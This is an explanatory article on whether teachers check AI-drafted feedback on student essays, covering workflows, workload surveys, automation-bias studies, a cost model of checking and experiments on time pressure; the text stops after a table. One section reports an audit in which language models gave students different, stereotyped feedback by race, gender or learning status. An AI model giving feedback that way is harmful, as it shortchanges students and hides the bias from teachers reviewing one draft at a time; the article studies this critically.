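# Do teachers check AI-written feedback? How tool design and time pressure affect review

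## How AI feedback tools work and where the teacher comes in

AI feedback tools draft comments, and often marks, on student work. Schools and universities use them mostly for writing. With most of these tools, a teacher or, in large university courses, a teaching assistant (a student employed to grade and comment) is meant to check the draft before the student sees it. Researchers have begun to study what makes people check the drafts and what leads them to pass them on unread.

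AI feedback tools come in two broad kinds. The older kind, automated writing evaluation, flags errors of grammar, spelling and punctuation and sometimes gives a score (Hyland, 2026, *AI Feedback to L2 Writers*). Newer tools use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and can also explain an error, comment on organisation or argument, and answer follow-up questions. *'They want You to Read Their Work'* (Doyle, Nash and colleagues, 2025) describes a narrow example, a demonstration tool that the company Faculty built in a project for England's Department for Education. The tool gave feedback on the spelling, punctuation, grammar and vocabulary of typed work by eight- and nine-year-olds, and produced a study activity for each pupil.

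Hyland calls AI feedback "selectively reliable". It is good on grammar, phrasing and clarity, but weaker on argument, the conventions of a subject and what the student was trying to say. The same text can also get different feedback if it is submitted twice. A teacher can confirm a comment about a missing comma by looking at one sentence, but to confirm a comment about the argument she has to read the argument. Checking therefore tends to take the most time and attention for the comments that are most likely to be wrong.

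### One essay, from submission to release

A fourteen-year-old might write a 600-word history essay on the outbreak of the First World War that puts Germany's invasion of Belgium before Austria-Hungary's declaration of war on Serbia. That order is backwards, and the student's explanation depends on it.

After the student uploads the essay, the teacher can decide whether to run it through the tool and can add context such as the essay question, class notes or an earlier draft. If she adds nothing, the model has only the essay and any general instructions from the tool. Hyland points out that AI treats each text in isolation unless someone provides the earlier ones.

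The teacher can then set the rubric, the list of criteria for judging the work. She can write her own, paste in the examination board's, or adjust one that comes with the tool. If she does nothing, the tool uses a generic rubric or none. The rubric deserves care because a badly worded criterion will distort the draft feedback for the whole class, and the teacher only has to correct it once.

The tool then sends the essay, the rubric and its own instructions to the model, which generates an AI draft, meaning a comment, mark or judgment that a person may use, change or discard. Here the draft praises the essay's "clear chronology" and suggests more linking words between paragraphs. The teacher has little to do at this step except ask for another version if she wants one. The tool can produce drafts for a whole class within minutes. A teacher who marks by hand reads each essay before commenting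 on it, but the tool gives her 28 comments on essays she may not have read.

The teacher can approve the AI draft, edit it, discard it or write her own comment. The tool's default determines what happens if she does nothing. It may leave the comment box empty, so that no comment is sent, or fill the box with the AI draft, ready to send. Reviewing the draft means reading it against the student's work and deciding whether it is right and fit to send, which is harder when the screen shows the draft without the essay.

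Peetz Stephens (2026), in *How AI Could Help or Hurt Student Testing*, reports that researchers on a panel for American educators advised checking AI scores and comments against the rubric and for errors. A teacher who checked only against the rubric would miss the problem in the history essay, because praise for chronology fits a rubric that lists chronology. She has to go back to the student's paragraphs to see that the events are in the wrong order.

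The last step is release, when the teacher can send the feedback to one student, send it to the whole class or hold it back. If she does nothing, the student waits, unless the tool returns feedback automatically. In that case, the student receives the model's draft unedited. The teacher can still correct a comment afterwards, but by then the student may have read it and started revising.

### Four workflows

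These choices combine into four workflows, which differ in how much the teacher must do before the student sees any feedback. Many products allow more than one, depending on the settings.

| Workflow | What the teacher does before release | If the teacher does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-return | Sets up the assignment | The student receives the AI draft |
| Bulk approval | Releases a whole class's drafts with one action | All the drafts wait |
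| Draft-by-draft approval | Approves, edits or discards each draft | That student's draft waits |
| Own judgment first | Decides on a mark or comment, then sees the AI draft | The student waits, and the AI draft stays hidden |

Auto-return sends feedback to students without the teacher's approval. She may look at it later, but she can then only correct what the student has already received. Auto-return suits low-stakes practice, where a student wants a quick response and a wrong comment does limited harm, but it is much less suitable for marks that count.

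Bulk approval keeps a teacher formally in charge, but her single click looks the same whether she has read every draft or none. She can still check sensibly by reading the drafts for students she worries about, or by using triage, which means using a signal such as a low confidence score or an unusual mark to focus her limited time on the drafts most likely to need it. Triage misses problems that the signal doesn't pick up. If the model gives the chronology comment a high confidence score, for example, triage by confidence will not flag the history essay.

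Draft-by-draft approval requires the teacher to act at least once for each student. This gives her a chance to read each draft, though she can click through 28 of them in a couple of minutes. The default can matter most in this workflow because she decides dozens of times in a row whether to leave the box as it is or change it.

When the teacher judges first, she reads the essay and settles on a mark or the main points of a comment before the AI draft appears. This is a form of deliberate friction, a step added to make a person think before accepting a suggestion. It is meant to limit anchoring, the tendency of a mark or judgment seen first to influence a person's own. The teacher still has to read every essay, so the tool can save her little more than the time spent writing. She may also accept the draft without reading it, for example because its mark of 14 out of 20 matches hers.

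### Why time is short

The international figures come from TALIS, the OECD's 2024 survey of teachers. The OECD's *The demands of teaching* reports that full-time lower secondary teachers spend on average 9% of their working time on marking and correcting, compared with 43% on teaching and 14% on planning lessons. Forty percent of teachers report too much marking as a source of stress, and the share is at least 20% in every education system. Between 2018 and 2024, marking time rose in 16 systems and fell in six.

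Those shares suggest that teachers spend roughly four hours a week on marking, or a little more. *Japan's Teachers Work Longest Hours in OECD*, an article on the same survey, gives the OECD average for classroom teaching as 22.7 hours a week. If that is 43% of the total, the total is about 53 hours and marking takes about 4.7 of them. But teachers estimated each task separately, and their estimates add up to well over the 41 hours or so that lower secondary teachers work in a week, according to The Japan Times. If marking takes 9% of 41 hours, it takes 3.7 hours.

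Suppose a teacher has five classes of 28 students, and every student hands in a 600-word essay in the same week. At 240 words a minute, reading the 140 essays once takes five hours and fifty minutes. That is more than the higher estimate of her weekly marking time, and it doesn't include checking the AI-written comments against the essays.

England's Department for Education runs a yearly workload survey, and the newest results came out in November 2026. Chantler-Hicks (2026) reports in *Teacher and leader workload rates remain high* that more than 10,700 teachers and school leaders took part, and that full-time teachers worked around 50 hours a week. About a quarter of respondents called their workload acceptable, according to Tes' *Just 1 in 4 teachers say workload is acceptable* (2026).

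The department's *WLTL Wave 4 research report* found that 38% of teachers and middle leaders surveyed in 2025 said they spent too much time on marking, down from 43% in 2024. Among secondary teachers, the share varied widely by subject. It was 55% for those teaching English or history, 31% in mathematics and 19% in music. The subjects with the highest shares are largely those with long written answers, where a language model can save the most writing and where its comments take longest to check.

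That survey question asked whether teachers spent too much time on marking, not how many hours they spent. For the hours, Doyle and colleagues cite a 2019 department report, which put marking at over six hours a week. That figure may now be too high, because teachers' average working week has since fallen from 49.5 hours to 46.9. Doyle and colleagues also cite a study in which one extra hour of marking a week was associated with a larger drop in teachers' wellbeing than four extra hours of teaching. In further education, FE News' *Protected Time Worth the Equivalent of a 10% Pay Rise* (2026) covers a survey of 1,321 teachers in England, which found that protected time for marking, administration and learner support would do about as much to keep them in the job as a 10% pay rise.

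The tools' makers are therefore responding to a real need to save time on marking. Doyle and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could save the average teacher around three hours of marking a week, which would be about half of the English figure. Whether teachers can save that time and still review the feedback depends on which part of marking the tool replaces. Marking an essay by hand means reading it, judging it and writing the comment. A tool can take over the writing, but a teacher who reviews each draft properly still has to read and judge the essay, and has to read the draft as well. If she saves more time than she used to take to write comments, she must be doing less of the reading or judging. Teachers themselves report mixed savings. *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'* (Kenney, 2026) covers a poll in which half of the teachers said that AI had cut their workload,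 but only a third said that it had cut their hours.

### What would count as evidence of review

A feedback tool's log can record unchanged acceptance, meaning the teacher sent the draft exactly as written. It can also be used to calculate an edit rate, the share of drafts the teacher changed before sending. What happened to the text is the easiest thing to observe, but neither figure measures whether the teacher reviewed the draft.

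If the history teacher sends the AI's draft comment unchanged, she may have read the essay and agreed with every word, in which case she missed the mistake too. She may also have skimmed the comment and thought it sounded right, or never opened it. The log entry is the same in each case. A careful teacher would accept a good draft unchanged, and this should happen more often as the model improves. A rising acceptance rate could therefore mean that the tool is getting better or that teachers are checking less carefully.

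Edits are just as hard to interpret. Our teacher might change "Good work" to "Lovely work, and so much neater than last time" and leave the praise for chronology where it is. The log then records the draft as edited, although the feedback still tells the student that the order of events was right.

A little arithmetic shows how far an edit rate can mislead. Call the share of wrong drafts *e*, the share of wrong drafts that the teacher alters *d*, and the share of right drafts that she alters *f*. Then

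edit rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

and one observed number has to stand for three unknown ones. Say that 10 drafts in 100 are wrong. One teacher reads everything, corrects nine of the ten and changes the tone of one good draft. Another reads nothing and personalises the greeting on every tenth draft, one of which happens to contain an error that she leaves alone. Both have an edit rate of 10%. The first teacher lets one error through and the second lets through all ten.

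To measure properly whether teachers catch errors in AI-written feedback, someone else has to establish which drafts are wrong, either by planting mistakes or by having experts mark the same student work independently. Planting makes it clear which errors teachers should catch, but planted mistakes may be easier to spot than the ones models actually make. Experts can judge a model's natural errors, but they often disagree, especially about argument and quality. Either method also has to cover omissions, because a draft that fails to mention the reversed chronology in a student's essay may contain no false sentence for the teacher to catch.

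When researchers know which drafts contain errors, they can count correct acceptances and correct rejections separately. A correct acceptance is a right draft that the teacher lets stand. A correct rejection is a wrong draft that she discards or repairs, and it should count only if the error is gone from what the student receives. Adding the two together hides missed errors, the failure that matters most. If 90 of 100 drafts are right, a teacher who approves them all unread makes the right decision 90 times but catches none of the ten errors. The opposite habit is also a problem, because a teacher who throws out every draft catches all ten errors but loses 90 good comments.

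Reading time helps explain the counts. Nobody reads a 600-word essay and the comment on it in six seconds, so a very short interval between opening and sending is good evidence that the teacher didn't review the work on that screen. It is weaker evidence that she didn't review it at all, because she may have read the essays on paper earlier. A long interval shows even less, since she may have left the page open while doing something else. The best records would show the time spent on the essay and on the draft comment separately.

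Reading an AI draft can shift even a careful teacher's judgement towards it. Error counts and review times will not fully reveal this effect, known as anchoring. To detect it, researchers need marks on the same work from comparable teachers who saw no AI draft or a different one.

The last difficulty is that a good tool makes few errors. If 5% of drafts are wrong, a teacher with 140 essays will see about seven bad ones, too few for researchers to distinguish a fairly careful checker from a very careful one. Researchers can add more errors, but a teacher who keeps finding mistakes has a reason to keep looking. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without enough checking, may be strongest when the tool has been right for weeks, and a short experiment with many errors does not reproduce those conditions.

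## Why people stop checking work that is usually right

Most of the evidence on why people stop checking comes from aviation and medicine, where pilots and doctors have worked with automated advice for decades. Like teachers reviewing an AI draft, they should compare the advice with other evidence before accepting it. Many don't, and a system's good record makes them less likely to catch its errors.

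### Following bad advice and missing what it leaves out

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on AI advice in hiring, quotes Mosier and colleagues, who say automation bias causes two kinds of error. People make commission errors when they follow wrong advice, and omission errors when they miss a problem because the system didn't point it out.

The AI draft praised the history essay's backwards chronology, and a teacher who sends that praise makes a commission error. If the draft had mentioned only linking words, a teacher who sent it would have made an omission error. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that doctors seem most inclined to stop looking when a machine advises that a case is normal. The nearest equivalent in marking is a draft that contains no criticism.

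Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, pooled four healthcare studies that compared decisions made with wrong automated advice to decisions made with no advice. People given wrong advice made the wrong decision 231 times out of 427, compared with 172 out of 407 for people given none. After weighting the studies, she estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). The tasks were hard, since people got more than 40% of them wrong without advice.

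A stricter measure counts only the cases where someone had the right answer, saw the advice and switched to a wrong one. Goddard found four studies that reported this, with rates between 6% and 11% of cases. In one of them, by Westbrook, clinicians made this kind of switch in 7% of cases, but they still answered more questions correctly after using the system (50%) than before (29%). *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), the journal version of the review, concludes that most research finds better performance overall but often overlooks the new errors these systems cause.

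Researchers can count how often people switch answers only if those people commit to an answer first. A teacher who opens the AI draft before reading the essay has no earlier judgment to abandon, so most feedback tools would have no record of this kind of error.

### Where the attention goes

The main theoretical account comes from Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Researchers had usually studied automation bias separately from complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. People monitor automation badly while doing other tasks by hand, because those tasks compete for their attention.

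Moving attention away from a reliable system is often sensible. A teacher whose AI-written feedback already looks finished can turn to planning tomorrow's lesson, but may then miss errors in the feedback. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch errors when the system has been generally reliable, they have several tasks at once and they are at the end of a shift. A teacher who approves comments from a usually reliable tool at ten in the evening, with a lesson still to plan, is in a similar position.

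The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Goddard cites Sarter's suggestion that high time pressure pushes people towards the system's advice, but also a study by Xu in which people performed better on harder trials, perhaps because they inspected the data more closely. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes the findings on time pressure as ambiguous and suggests that the effect may depend on the task. Evidence from aviation or medicine therefore can't establish how a marking deadline affects teachers.

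### Why experience and warnings help less than expected

Experienced people resist bad advice better, but not by enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested category on the standard scale for breast imaging. The radiologists believed a new AI product had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had simulated it. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

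Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These results show that ten good suggestions can be enough to make people follow bad ones. They don't predict how often radiologists go wrong in practice, because the system was simulated and made so many errors.

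Experience with a subject can also affect checking differently from experience with a tool. Goddard found that people who knew the task well tended to rely less on automated advice, although there were exceptions. But in a study by Bailey, people who had more experience with a particular system monitored it less closely. A history teacher with twenty years' experience may be good at spotting events in the wrong order and still stop looking for them after a term of sound drafts.

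Evidence is mixed on whether warnings reduce automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in personnel selection, cites a flight simulation in which people who learned about the bias and were encouraged to verify the system performed better than a control group. Goddard also found conflicting results on training. A warning can remind a teacher to check, but it doesn't make checking faster or help her identify which of 28 drafts might be wrong.

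Adding a second person may not help either, since crews in the same flight simulation were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Accountability looks more promising. *Check the box!* cites simulations in which responsibility for overall performance or accuracy reduced the bias, and Goddard found two studies in which outside pressure to account for decisions made people more vigilant. In a third study, outside pressure had no effect, but people who already felt accountable made fewer errors. A school policy that makes teachers responsible for AI feedback may therefore change little if they don't feel responsible for it.

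### What language models add

Newer work suggests that the bias carries over to language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized study in which physicians followed a language model's diagnostic reasoning even when it was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that language models make the problem worse, because fluent and confident wording can suggest more certainty than the content deserves. However, it reports finding no study that had tested this directly.

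The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomized experiment that is closer to marking, in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. So a teacher might notice that a comment is wrong and still leave it if rewriting it is tedious enough.

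The older account is that people fail to check because they trust the system or are busy with other tasks, but the effort of checking matters too. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when verifying the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the problem from scratch. An explanation that is hard to verify is one more thing to take on trust.

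### When a check is worth the time

A simple model can show when checking pays. Let *p* be the chance that a draft contains an error, *d* the chance that checking finds it, *L* the cost of letting it through and *c* the checking cost, meaning the time and attention needed to find out whether the draft is right. On average, each check prevents harm worth *p* × *d* × *L*, so the check pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

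Both sides have to be in the same unit. If *c* is in minutes, *L* can be the number of minutes worth spending to prevent the error.

Suppose a teacher's check of a draft takes two minutes and finds 80% of errors (all numbers in this example are invented). If 10% of drafts are wrong, she has to check 12.5 drafts on average to catch one error, which takes 25 minutes. Checking is worthwhile only if missing that error would be worse than losing 25 minutes. If the model improves and 2% of drafts are wrong, she has to check 62.5 drafts to catch one error, which takes 125 minutes, so missing the error would have to be worse than losing that much time.

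A deadline raises *c* because it makes each minute more valuable. If grades are due in the morning, a minute tonight may be worth three ordinary minutes, so a two-minute check counts as six.

| Share of drafts that are wrong | Cost an error must exceed, ordinary day (*c* = 2) | Cost an error must exceed, near a deadline (*c* = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 minutes | 75 minutes |
| 2% | 125 minutes | 375 minutes |

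So as models improve, a teacher who weighs the time checking takes against its benefits will check less. This may or may not leave students worse off. If she checks all 1,000 drafts from the weaker model, she spends over 33 hours and catches 80 of the 100 errors, so 20 reach students. If she checks none of 1,000 drafts from the better model, she spends no time and 20 errors still reach students. They are no worse off, but they gain nothing from the better model. If she had checked those drafts as carefully as before, only four errors would have reached them.

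The teacher spends the effort *c* on checking, but most of the loss *L* falls on the student. A tired teacher may therefore stop checking well before stopping makes sense for the class. Accountability can be seen as a way to shift some of the student's loss to the teacher.

The average error rate also hides large differences between comments. Suppose 1% of comments about commas are wrong, and a six-second check finds 95% of the errors. Checking is then worthwhile if a missed error would waste more than about 10.5 minutes. If 20% of comments about the argument are wrong, but a check takes four minutes and finds only 60% of the errors, a missed error would have to waste more than 33 minutes. Although the comments about argument are twenty times as likely to be wrong, a teacher who is short of time has more reason to check the comments about commas, unless she thinks a wrong comment on argument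 does more than three times as much harm. It may well do so, since it can lead a student to rewrite a sound essay.

The model counts only the errors that a check removes, but a teacher who reads an essay also learns what the student has understood. It also assumes that the teacher knows *p*. In practice, she learns how often the tool is wrong mainly by checking, and once she stops, her estimate stays the same. If the company changes the tool, or she sets a type of essay that it handles badly, she may not find out. Checking a few drafts at random would keep her estimate current, even when no single check seemed worth two minutes.

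### Rare errors are harder to see

Research on visual search suggests that *d* would fall as errors became rarer, rather than stay at 80% as it did in the worked example. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in images of jumbled objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Searchers who seldom find anything tend to give up on each image sooner, and they become more willing to answer that nothing is there.

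Reading an essay is a different task from scanning an image, so those percentages don't transfer, but teachers probably also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. If the drop from 10% to 2% wrong drafts also reduced the teacher's chance of noticing an error from 80% to 50%, a missed error would have to waste more than 200 minutes, rather than 125, for checking to be worth the time. Better models would then discourage checking and make the remaining checks less effective.

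Goddard cites a possible remedy from research on complacency, which found that people monitored an automated system more carefully when its reliability varied than when it stayed constant. Feedback tools already vary in reliability, as they are better on grammar than on argument, but a teacher benefits only if she can tell which kind of comment she is reading.

### What reading one draft at a time cannot reveal

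A teacher could also miss some faults while reading every draft carefully. If an AI model treats some students differently from others, each comment can look reasonable, and the problem appears only when the teacher compares comments across students. In the model above, *d* is close to zero for this kind of error, however long the teacher spends on a draft.

*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) looked for such differences by keeping the essays the same and changing the description of the student. It used 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders (aged about 13 or 14). Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that the "Face on Mars" is a natural landform. Four language models commented on every essay: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3.3 70B and Llama-3.1 8B.

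In the basic prompt, the researchers told the model to act as a middle school English teacher and write comments to help the student revise. They then added a sentence about the student, for example that she was an English language learner or was unmotivated to succeed in the class. For most descriptions, they also ran a contrasting version, for example replacing "unmotivated" with "motivated" or "Black" with "White".

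One model's feedback for a supposed high achiever included praise for a "compelling argument" and a suggestion to address counterarguments. Comments for supposed low achievers focused on spelling and unclear sentences. Supposed English language learners got more comments on grammar and fewer on evidence and reasoning. One model's feedback for a supposedly female student included "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!", whereas comments for male students focused on evidence and logic. A teacher could read any of these comments next to the essay and find nothing wrong with it, since the spelling mistakes, for example, are real.

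To measure the pattern, Tan and colleagues listed the 20 words that most distinguished the feedback for each description, excluding common words and words about the essay topic. They then calculated what share of the feedback those words made up with and without the description.

| Description added to the prompt | Share of marked words without it | Change with it, in percentage points | Relative change |
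|---|---|---|---|
| English language learner | 4.9% | +3.8 | +78% |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | +3.3 | +102% |
| Low achievement | 10.6% | +2.4 | +22% |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | +4.3 | +74% |
| Black | 1.0% | +1.9 | +180% |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | +2.0 | +118% |
| Asian | 2.4% | +1.4 | +59% |
| Female | 6.1% | +0.6 | +9% |

The largest relative increases partly reflect low starting points. The researchers also drew each word list from the same feedback in which they counted the words, which tends to make the differences look larger. We can't tell from word counts whether students would have learned less from the comments. Tan and colleagues accept that some adjustment to the student may be good. They object that the models followed stereotypes and that most platforms don't disclose how they instruct the model to adapt.

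When the researchers gave the model only a name that suggested a race or gender, the effects were smaller and less consistent. This matters because a teacher is more likely to leave a name on an essay than to type in the student's race. But tools that connect to a school's records may have access to much more. Sparks (2026) quotes Phalen in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race* as saying that outsiders don't know what information the tools receive from those records.

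All four models are now old, and Sparks notes that the audit did not include the newest ones. Tan and colleagues doubt that larger models alone will solve the problem, citing research that found similar biases across several generations of models. Nobody can tell from this audit how large the effects would be with a current model in a commercial tool.

The audit does show how hard it would be for one teacher to discover such a bias. She sees only the comment written for the student who submitted the essay, not the one the same essay would have received if the tool had been given a different student's details. She also has too few essays. When Tan and colleagues repeated their analysis with smaller samples, the word lists became reasonably stable only at about 300 essays per description, and even a teacher with five classes has only 140. The pattern may also seem normal to teachers. Tan and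 colleagues cite research in which teachers themselves gave minority students more praise and less criticism.

A company or school district could run the comparison by submitting the same essays with different descriptions. A teacher can at least limit what she tells the tool. Sparks describes Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas who generally leaves out background about individual students and asks for feedback based on her rubric and the skills the assignment is meant to develop. She might still add that a student usually writes one to three sentences and is working towards four or five.

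### Reasons to check less, and the opposite mistake

Leaving a draft unread can be a reasonable choice. Holstein, Aleven and Rummel (2020) describe "human–AI hybrid adaptivity", in which teachers and software adapt instruction together, each adding to what the other can notice, decide and do. On that view, a teacher needn't repeat everything the tool has done. She might leave the comments on commas to the tool and spend her time on the arguments, or on the three students who seem lost. Under the cost model, this is reasonable as long as she has a fair idea of where the tool goes wrong and takes the student's loss seriously. The paper offers a framework for dividing the work, but whether busy teachers divide it this way or simply do less of it remains an empirical question.

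People can also rely on automation too little. In forecasting experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when it did better than a human forecaster. The researchers named this algorithm aversion in 2015. A teacher who catches one absurd comment in the first week may likewise decide the tool is useless and discard many good comments after that. Goddard observed that medical researchers had studied the neglect of automated advice far more than excessive reliance on it.

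Deference to machines may partly be deference to advice in general. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes three experiments in which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave people numeric predictions about teachers and attributed them either to an algorithm or to a human expert. People were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert in any of the experiments, and the civil servants in the third were less likely to. A teacher might be just as ready to pass on a colleague's draft comments unread. To separate the two explanations, a study would have to include drafts that people believed a colleague had written.

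### What the theories predict about interfaces

If divided attention is the main cause, a tool should make doubtful comments stand out and keep the rest of the screen plain. Goddard's review offers some support for this. In a study by Berner, people were more likely to follow wrong advice when the screen displayed it prominently. In another, by McGuirl, people relied on a system more appropriately when it showed an updated confidence level with each piece of advice instead of one fixed overall figure. Sarter's work suggested that showing people the situation is safer than telling them what to do. On that principle, a feedback tool would point to the two paragraphs in which the events may be out of order and leave the teacher to write the comment.

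In the cost model, where the tool displays the essay matters more. Showing each comment beside the sentence it refers to should increase checking because it reduces *c*, while making the teacher open another window should reduce checking. If the box already contains the AI draft, accepting it is the easiest action, so the model predicts that teachers will accept more drafts unchanged. Leaving the box empty makes an unread comment slightly more trouble to send but no easier to check. Teachers might therefore send fewer AI comments without checking the ones they do send any more closely.

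The cost model also predicts that a compulsory "I have reviewed this" button will do little good, because it takes time without helping the teacher find errors. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that mandatory verification can use up scarce time or become a formality. Requiring a teacher to reach her own judgment before she sees the draft is a stronger measure, and *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that it reduces over-reliance. But the accounting paper notes that verification can make people more attached to a mistaken first view. Researchers have since compared several such steps in controlled experiments.

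Research on rare targets suggests that teachers would catch more errors if a tool occasionally inserted a deliberately wrong draft and told them afterwards whether they had noticed. Errors would then be frequent enough to be worth looking for, but checking the planted ones would take some time, and one might reach a student. Research on algorithm aversion suggests that teachers who keep seeing bad drafts may also give up on the good ones. Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its output, even slightly. An edit button might therefore keep teachers using the tool, but a teacher who has changed a few words may feel that she has checked the whole comment.

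## Controlled experiments on time pressure, order and added steps

In a controlled experiment, researchers know which advice is wrong and decide who sees it, so they can count how often people follow the wrong advice. They can also change one condition at a time, such as how long people have or whether they form a view before the advice appears. Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public. The few experiments with teachers measured the marks they gave, which are easier to compare than comments.

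### Working against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues gave US adults recruited online logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicine to imaginary aliens. Participants needed no medical knowledge. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and rules linking symptoms to medicines. One medicine was best, another was acceptable and the rest were wrong. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, the acceptable one 20% and a wrong one 20%, and it gave a short reason.

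One group saw the AI's recommendation along with the puzzle. A second group answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. A third group had no AI, and a fourth got a random mix of these three arrangements.

In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with two timers on the screen or with none. One timer counted down the session, and the other counted down 60 seconds for each puzzle. The puzzle timer turned red at zero, but people could keep working.

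In the table below, the best medicine scores 1, the acceptable one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. "Poor advice" means any recommendation other than the best medicine.

| When the advice appeared | Timers | Seconds per puzzle | Average score | Poor advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 86 | 0.66 | – |
| Never | Yes | 44 | 0.51 | – |
| With the puzzle | No | 76 | 0.77 | 41% |
| With the puzzle | Yes | 41 | 0.74 | 59% |
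| After a first answer | No | 79 | 0.79 | 36% |
| After a first answer | Yes | 55 | 0.76 | 44% |

When the advice came with the puzzle, people with timers followed 59% of the poor advice, compared with 41% for people without them, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.008). The difference was smaller among people who answered before seeing the advice, and Swaroop and colleagues call it marginal.

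These figures cover only poor advice, so we can't tell from them whether hurried people also followed good advice more often. That would have been a reasonable response to the timers, since someone who copied every recommendation would have scored about 0.70 with almost no work, while hurried people without AI scored only 0.51. Similarly, a teacher in a hurry might produce better feedback by relying on a tool than by rushing through the essays alone, depending on how good the tool is and how much worse her feedback gets when she rushes.

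The smaller experiment, with 159 people, found no clear effect of time pressure. Participants worked in four five-minute blocks, with timers in every other block. People who saw the advice with the puzzle followed 51% of the poor advice without timers and 56% with them (*p* = 0.13). The time pressure seems to have carried over into the untimed blocks, because people who had already done a timed block kept working fast without timers. Teachers might likewise keep rushing after a week of deadlines, but 20 minutes of puzzles is weak evidence for that.

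Time pressure can also make people rely on advice less. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and colleagues in which everyone answered before seeing the AI's recommendation. Giving people less time for their first answer did not consistently make them rely on the AI more, and giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on it less. People in a hurry may keep the answer they already have because changing it takes time, which would explain the results of both studies. In Cao's study that was their own answer, but for people who saw the advice with the puzzle, it could be the AI's. If this is right, a marking deadline should do the most harm when the AI draft is already in the comment box.

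*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) examines how critical thinking is affected by when people get access to a language model and how much time they have. It studies critical thinking in general, which is quite different from checking a particular comment. No experiment seems to have timed teachers while they checked AI drafts, so the effect of a marking deadline is still unknown.

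### Seeing a suggested mark first

No published laboratory or online experiment with schoolteachers or essay raters seems to have tested whether seeing an AI's suggested mark first changes the mark they give, although three come close.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked whether teachers defer more to a machine than to a colleague. They showed 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece a student exercise with five answers, a list showing which answers were right, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. In one version, four answers were right, so the work deserved 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. In the other, only one was right, so the work deserved 2 and the suggestion was too generous. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an algorithm had. Each teacher then gave the exercise their own mark.

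The researchers measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the 5 would be three marks out. When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers were 1.38 marks out on average if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.58 if they thought it came from an algorithm. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the error by 0.30 marks (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the average error with the colleague label. When the suggestion was too generous, the averages were 1.93 for a colleague and 1.81 for an algorithm, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

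The AI label made teachers slightly worse at correcting a harsh mark, by less than a third of a mark out of ten. The size of the errors under both labels is more striking, because teachers had a list showing exactly which answers were right. Every teacher saw a suggested mark of 5, so we don't know how much of the error came from anchoring. Some teachers may have had their own ideas about what four right answers out of five are worth.

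Goulas and colleagues found the clearest effects of the AI label among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. A school might pick teachers from some of these groups to try out a new tool. But the researchers advise caution about the differences between groups because some confidence intervals overlap.

Their explanation for the main result is also weakly supported. They suggest that teachers let harsh AI marks stand because the teachers saw the algorithm as competent and responsible. But they asked teachers about this only after the marking, and teachers on average rated the algorithm as less able than the colleague, even when the mark was harsh.

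The nearest experiment on whole essays is a small one in Beijing. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024) recruited ten trainee teachers with no current grading experience and five experienced high school English teachers. Each scored 50 short English essays by Chinese high school students from 0 to 20. They then saw the AI's scores, its confidence in them and a written explanation, and could revise their own scores.

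The researchers compared everyone's marks with those that experienced teachers had originally given the essays. They used a measure called quadratic weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The weight of each disagreement is the square of its size, so a gap of four marks counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

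| Who marked | Before seeing the AI's score | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten trainees | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Five experienced teachers | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| The AI alone | 0.73 | – |

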